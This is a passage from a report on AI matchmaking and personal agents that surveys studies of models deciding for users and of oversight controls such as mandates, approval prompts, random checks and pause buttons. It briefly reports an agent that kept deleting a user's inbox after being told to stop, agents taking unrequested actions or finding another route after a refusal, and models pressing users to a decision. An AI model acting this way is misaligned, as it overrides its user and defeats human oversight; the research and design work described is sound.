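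Larger companies are moving the same way. In March, Bumble announced Bee, an assistant then in internal testing that learns about members in private chats and presents one match (The Next Web, 2026). Imperatrice (2026) reported in July that the creator of Hinge had raised $18 million for Overtone, which plans to replace profiles and swiping with AI. In August, Bumble's chief executive told investors that the company wanted "fewer, better, and more considered signals" in place of fast swiping (Fortune, 2026). The industry's main figures are weakening, so the change may be due as much to tired customers as to better matchmaking.

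The South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old member of Known, who spent about 15 minutes answering questions from its AI voice. Weeks later she received one match, with a written summary of why the two might be compatible. He was not her type, and she was not keen to pay $15 to meet him.

Known and Bee both explain their choice, but the explanation may also be true of 50 other members, just as "matches your interests" was true of candidate X. The press accounts mention no service that tells members how many people it considered or who ranked second. Ditto's claim to have found the best match is even harder to check, because a student would need to know how well simulated dates predict real ones.

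Members can judge a matchmaker by its results, but only slowly. Suppose one random pairing in 20 would lead to a second date, and a good service achieves one in five. After five matches, a member of the good service still has a 33 per cent chance of having had no second date, compared with 77 per cent if the pairings are random. With a match every three weeks, she would have about 17 in a year, which would cost $255 at Known's price. The chance of no second date would then be 2 per cent with the good service and 42 per cent with random pairings, so a year without one would be fairly good evidence against the service.

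When an agent picks one partner for a member, she can still refuse, try another service or meet someone at work. The agent's choice can also widen her options. One Ditto user told the student newspaper Daily Nexus (2026) that the service would never get her wishes quite right, but that she can be judgemental and it might give her a different perspective on whom to date. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about shaped wants.

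The danger would be greater if one service matched most single people in a city. Known's co-founder told Axios that using it should feel like an introduction by a friend who "knows everybody in your city". A person whom such a service never suggested would have few other ways to be noticed. The service could also set the rules for dating. Amata already blocks members temporarily from matching if they cancel two dates in a row. That protects the people they would have let down, but it would be a much heavier penalty if members had no other service to use.

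### What assistants do when asked to decide

These cases raise the question of whether today's assistants leave important decisions to their users. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. In one set, a user asks the model to make an important life decision and says she will act on the answer. A second model then deducts points from replies that make the decision for her.

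The average score was 39.2 per cent, ranging from 17.8 per cent for xAI's models to 59.5 per cent for Anthropic's. A typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. In another set, users held an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicted with a conventional benefit such as money. Anthropic's models scored lowest here, at 25.1 per cent, because they more often steered users towards the conventional benefit. A developer's models can thus leave decisions to users and still push them towards particular values.

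These models are now old, and each test consisted of a single message. The scoring is also debatable, since a trusted adviser does not necessarily weaken a client's autonomy by giving a recommendation the client asked for. People who scored a sample of replies often disagreed with one another.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in 48,540 conversations, in which simulated users pressed the models over six turns. The table gives the results on decisions and autonomy, with the overall average for comparison.

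| What the tests covered | Showed the desirable behaviour | Avoided the undesirable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 measures | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Giving information while leaving the choice to the user | 47.1% | 25.6% |

In one conversation, a simulated user had to choose between a stable but stagnant job and a better one far from family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a way to compare the two jobs. When the user became frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." When challenged, it admitted it had been too certain and returned to the trade-offs. An auditor who read only the last message would not have seen that the model had told the user what to do.

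Outside experts agreed with the automated scoring in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. But they found the examples adequate for testing the intended behaviour in only 20 of 33 assessments. Every model failed every test for undesirable behaviour on one set of measures about intruding on users' planning, and the researchers want to recheck the scoring before attributing the failures to the models. The tests also relied on simulated users, so they cannot show whether a real person would have turned down the job.

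Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, had Claude models classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1 per cent in software development. In some, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied complete messages with instructions on when to send them. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) quotes a student who said she would not reply to a potential partner if she knew that AI had written the messages.

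The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of all conversations, or about 270 in this sample. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Perhaps people sometimes want to hand over a decision. But the finding means that a company cannot rely on satisfaction scores to detect a loss of autonomy, and training a model on those scores could make the problem worse.

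### Evidence over days, not years

None of this shows how far people rely on AI for important choices. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) defines delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or deliberation. It concludes that existing studies do not show that delegation is widespread, because most measure what people intend or report rather than what they do.

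Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a longer study than most, in which 992 participants talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had access to earlier conversations, another's used answers from a survey, and a third's had no information about the person. How close participants felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation. But the type of personalisation affected how much they disclosed and how receptive they were to advice.

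To test for over-reliance, the researchers asked participants at the end to propose new uses for a household item, and led them to believe that part of their bonus depended on how plausible their ideas were. They checked whether people accepted impossible suggestions from the AI. The test measures behaviour instead of opinions, though a mistake about a household item matters far less than one about a job. Every participant used an AI, so the trial cannot show how people would have changed over the same five days without one.

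*ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes long-term measures, such as whether users try less often to do things themselves, become distressed when the agent is unavailable, or keep delegating decisions they could reasonably make. These measures need a baseline from before people start using an agent. To test the argument that agents shape what people want, researchers would also have to randomly assign people to agents that show one option or many, and track their interests for years. Muse and Dots only launched in September, so nobody has been able to follow their users for more than three months.

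## Which controls keep people in charge?

People who use Muse or Dots today can't wait years for those studies, but they can limit what an agent does for them. Possible limits range from a spending cap to the right to take their data to a rival.

### A written mandate

Suppose the nurse lets her agent run errands as well as look for jobs. She writes a mandate, which sets explicit limits on what the agent may do without asking her.

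| Limit | Her rule | What it protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £50 per purchase, £150 a week | Her savings | The agent stays within the budget and wastes £149 |
| Categories | Groceries, train tickets and job applications, but never loans | Her freedom from debt | The agent picks "pay later" at a checkout and treats it as a purchase |
| Counterparties | Nobody at her current hospital | Her standing at work | A recruiter forwards her application to the hospital |
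| Data | Her qualifications and rota, but not her salary | Her bargaining position | The agent asks for "a 10 per cent rise, to £44,000" |

Putting a limit in an agent's instructions does not enforce it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. A payment card with a £150 limit is safer because the bank declines any payment over that amount, whatever the agent does.

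Limits on categories of action are harder to enforce because a program must determine what each action would do. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to label each tool by its consequences, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation with many deliberately difficult tools, a "never" rule failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have.

People also hesitate to write firm rules. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions a model had flagged. A third group started by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action.

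| Group | Decisions per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18 | 60% |
| Decided on flagged actions | 10 | 54% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its participants decided little in advance. When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. The comparison is imperfect, because Yan recruited some of the third group after random assignment had ended. But the second group's result is also discouraging, since participants approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions even though the model had flagged all seven.

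### Forty decisions a day

Suppose the nurse's agent makes 40 decisions a day and she needs 30 seconds to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 20 minutes a day. She would probably start approving them without checking properly, since Yan's participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or 8 seconds each.

Instead, the agent could ask her only about decisions that cost more than a set amount, such as £30. If three of the 40 do, she checks those three and two chosen at random from the other 37, which takes two and a half minutes.

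| Error among the 37 small decisions | Chance that her random checks include it |
|---|---|
| One bad decision on one day | 5% |
| One bad decision every day | About 50% within 13 days, 95% within 54 days |
| Five bad decisions every day | 26% in a day, 87% in a week |

Random checks can reveal a bad habit, such as always buying from an expensive shop, but they will miss most isolated errors. The nurse may accept that, because the threshold caps the cost of each error. She also needs a limit on the daily total, because small losses can add up. Overpaying by £2 on all 37 decisions costs £74 a day. The agent could also get around the threshold by splitting a £90 order into three of £30.

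Requiring approval only for actions above a set price misses errors that cost nothing at first, such as the agent telling a recruiter the job seeker's salary. Actions that she cannot reverse should need her approval whatever they cost. Checking the agent's 40 decisions will not reveal a vacancy that it never found.

These figures hold only if she recognises every bad decision she sees. If she stops only 60 per cent of them, as the first group in Yan's study did, her chance of catching an isolated small error falls to about 3 per cent. She would also let through two in five bad decisions among the costly ones.

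How often an agent should ask for confirmation also depends on how reliable it is. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) were happy to confirm less often when accuracy was high. One said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself," but participants did want some checkpoints during a task instead of just one at the end.

### Why people approve too much

Too many approval requests can lead people to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, in some cases because the user wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough, for instance because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving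 out of habit or fatigue. An operator should therefore not take a month of approvals as proof that a user trusts the agent.

More informative approval prompts help people stay in charge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step doesn't reveal that the file contains raw invoices.

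The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
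| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the additional facts, and the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Unsafe requests would also be much rarer in ordinary use, so people would probably be less alert. Still, the best prompt took twice as long as the shortest but more than halved unsafe approvals, which is a reason to ask the nurse about five decisions in detail instead of 40 decisions with one line each.

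*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that lapses in oversight often happen without the user noticing. An agent could test its user by occasionally sending her a fake request that breaks her mandate and alerting her if she approves it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another way to reduce the number of prompts, in which the user approves a plan once instead of each step. However, a plan to "apply for suitable jobs" doesn't tell the nurse what the agent will write in each application. Refusals can also fail. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means if an agent can find another way to do the same thing. If the nurse refuses to let her agent email her salary to a recruiter, it might enter the figure in the recruiter's online form. Her refusal should therefore cover any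 way of sharing her salary with the recruiter, not just email.

### Showing the runner-up

An agent could show the best option it rejected and explain why. For example, it could tell the nurse, "I chose the 8:10 train for £48. The 8:40 costs £31 but arrives after your interview starts." She can check this in a few seconds and correct the agent if the interview has moved to the afternoon.

This protects her from misunderstandings better than from disloyalty, because an operator that earns commissions could leave the cheapest option out of the comparison.

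Even an honest comparison can make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### How people come to delegate

As people get used to an agent, they change how much they check its work. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang et al., 2025) studied this with an assistant that organises university seminars. The assistant tracks who has replied, proposes the next step, drafts the emails, and stops when its rules do not cover a situation. If a speaker asks to appear by Zoom, for example, the assistant asks the organiser and turns her answer into a rule for next time.

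Ten people used the system with simulated speakers for an hour on each of two days. Their reliance on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 out of 7. Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8, but their comfort with letting it send emails without their approval rose only from about 3 to 4.3. For emails asking a speaker to clarify something, comfort with automatic sending hardly changed. One participant explained that such emails usually fall outside the plan and the rules.

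Participants gave up routine work first and kept control where mistakes would embarrass them. They also said they were willing to delegate because they knew the assistant would stop and ask when it was unsure. This suggests that an assistant's mandate can develop as people use it, which may suit those who cannot write good rules on the first day.

The ratings measure comfort, though, not how many mistakes participants caught. All ten participants were aged 21 to 30 and used generative AI daily. In three later trials with real speakers, one of the two organisers began skipping full reviews of longer emails. People who review less depend more on the assistant to stop when its rules don't cover a situation. On 100 test messages, it correctly identified whether its rules applied 93 per cent of the time.

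### Settings that state a preference

Settings let people say what they want, which can differ from what a system infers from their behaviour. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news categories that 698 people said they liked with those they clicked on. For 77 per cent of them, the category they clicked most was one they had named. But the average overlap between the two lists was 0.23, about the same as when someone names three categories, clicks on three, and only one appears in both (1/5, or 0.2).

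A low overlap does not show which list is right, because people may click on things they regret or state interests they wish they had. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) studied young American adults and concluded that ranking by stated preferences is a promising complement to ranking by engagement.

How a system asks people what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview, and others filled in structured settings by hand. The study then compared the resulting feeds with a baseline feed.

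| How people stated their preferences | Preferred their own feed | No preference | Preferred the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Settings by hand | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Only the interview produced a reliable improvement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) gave users sliders for values such as achievement and humility, and notes that finer control can take more effort. It adds that people may not want their feeds to match their personal values. Someone who values achievement may still prefer pictures of dogs in the evening.

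A setting can also have little effect, as the Commission says of TikTok's "not interested" button. The DSA's option without profiling requires the platform to stop using the profile altogether, so the platform can't decide how much weight to give the user's choice. But Solarova and colleagues criticise the first audits for overlooking how users experience such controls, including whether they understand them and notice a change. Auditors should ask platforms how many people switch the option on and how many still have it on a month later. If hardly anyone uses it, the option may be hard to find or people may prefer the profiled feed, so a survey would also be needed to find out why.

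### Pause, undo and appeal

A pause button has to work even if the agent ignores it, as the agent in Yan's example ignored its user. The button should cut off the agent's access to the user's accounts instead of sending the agent a message. This can leave a task half done, for example with a train ticket cancelled but not replaced, so the agent should also list any tasks it had not finished.

A user can undo a refundable order but not a sent email. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the approval prompt whether an action can be reversed. An agent could also hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, so the user can still stop it. Cancellations also hurt the other party. If thousands of agents each book three restaurants to keep their users' options open and then cancel two, restaurants are left with empty tables.

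An appeal to a person helps when the system has made a mistake that the user cannot correct, such as wrongly closing her account. The reviewer needs access to the records and the power to change the result. If the reviewer lacks either, the appeal only delays the refusal. A reversal rate near zero might mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers approve whatever it decided. An inspector could tell the difference by submitting some cases with known errors.

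### The choice not to be listed

None of these controls helps Teo, the accountant whom another person's helper found without his asking. He needs a way to stay out of the search. Ideally, services would list only people who agree to be listed.

Deleting a profile may not be enough to keep someone out of a matching system. A service could rebuild the profile from the person's public posts or friends' contact lists, and the person would have to repeat the deletion request to every service. A shared do-not-contact list would avoid this repetition, but it would need some way to identify the person.

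Staying out can also make it harder for Teo to find a job. If only a few employers use a registry, he loses little. If most of them stop advertising vacancies because their agents search the registry, he has to choose between his privacy and finding a job. For him to have much of a choice about joining, employers would have to keep advertising openly.

### Leaving for a rival

The freedom to leave limits an operator's power even if few people leave, because the operator knows they could. Bluesky, a social network, already lets users choose who ranks the posts they see. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one such feed, for academic papers. When a user opens it, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's provider, which returns a ranked list of posts. Bluesky places no constraints on the list. A user who dislikes the ranking can open another feed without losing her account or contacts.

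Personal agents are harder to replace because they learn about their users. One organiser in Long's study needed four days and five meetings to prepare the assistant for a seminar series with 20 candidates. Someone who had to repeat that work with every new agent might keep a poor one. But the resulting rules and email templates were mostly in ordinary language, which another agent could probably read. The nurse should be able to export her mandate, corrections and past decisions, and what the agent has inferred about her.

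Data portability fails if a rival agent can't reach the same shops, employers or people. In a network where Meta's agents deal mainly with each other, a user could take all her data to a rival and still lose most of her possible matches. A dishonest rival could also offer a free agent just to collect the histories users bring with them.

### The FCA's guidance

According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the November guidance from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, covers regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A company whose agent moves money, arranges borrowing or gives financial advice may need authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for any AI system they buy.

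Firms must also prepare for customers who send an agent. They should work out how to recognize an agent, what it may do, what the customer has consented to and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. A bank could then refuse a loan application from the nurse's agent because her mandate excludes loans.

However, the bank would need a reliable way to check the mandate. The Mills Review, prepared for the FCA, said consumers must be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority", according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. It also said that the UK does not define an agent's identity and that separate standards may not work together.

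The FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to grant authority, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Yan's results suggest that consumers need help with both.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), first published in October and updated on 1 December, gives firms examples of good and poor practice drawn from supervision, contact with industry and trials in the FCA's AI Lab. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator called for clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

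Consumers seem to want such limits. The FCA's consumer research found that people become less willing to use AI in financial services as its autonomy increases. They also want safeguards and a remedy if something goes wrong.

### Too much work and too little power?

One objection to all these controls is that they give the user more work while the operator keeps its power. The operator designs the settings, decides what counts as a high-stakes decision and can change both. The user has more to approve, and if something goes wrong, the operator can point out that she approved it.

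Yan's study supports this objection. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, although the protection differed. Writing rules in advance also did not reliably save time. The Mills Review, as quoted by Insurance News, observes that a consumer may stay in control while "the work of understanding, comparing and acting has shifted away from them". Removing people's approval would give the operator even more power, but asking them to approve everything would not solve the problem. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, quotes a speech that said relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was unlikely to be realistic.

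Good defaults reduce what users must do to stay in charge. An agent could start with a low daily limit and no authority to borrow or to list its user in a registry. Users could loosen these settings, and those who never open them would still have some protection. But an operator that earns transaction fees has a reason to set generous limits, so a regulator may need to set the most important defaults.

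Unions and consumer groups could write standard mandates for their members and pool the results of random checks. Suppose an agent makes a certain error in one of every 1,000 small decisions. A user who checks two a day would see it about once every 500 days and might think it was bad luck. If 10,000 members each checked two a day, together they would see it about 20 times a day. Even if they recognised only half of these cases, the group would have good evidence within a week. It could then negotiate with the operator or complain to a regulator.

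If the operator refuses to change, members can leave together, which hurts it far more than losing one customer. The combination addresses the complaint about burden fairly well, but it addresses the complaint about power only where a rival exists and the operator cannot secretly evade the controls.

### Which controls need inspection?

The nurse can verify some controls herself. Her bank statement shows whether the agent stayed within its budget, and she can press the pause button to see if it works. Other controls depend on what happens inside the operator's systems.

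| Control | What the user can check | What an inspector needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on categories and data | Purchases and messages the agent shows her | Complete logs of the agent's actions and messages |
| Approval threshold and random checks | The decisions she receives | All decisions, and how the system chose the sample |
| Runner-up | Whether the offer exists | The other candidates and their scores |
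| Stated preferences | Whether her feed seems to change | The weight the setting gets, or tests with paired accounts |
| Appeal | The answer she gets | Reversal rates and the reviewers' powers |
| Choice not to be listed | Almost nothing | Stored and inferred profiles of people who opted out |
| Switching | Whether the exported file opens | What the operator kept back |

An operator could undermine random checks by choosing two decisions that make its agent look good. To prevent this, the operator should commit to the day's complete log before anyone draws the sample, and the random numbers should come from a source it does not control. The nurse could then trust that her two and a half minutes of checking covered a fair sample of her agent's decisions.
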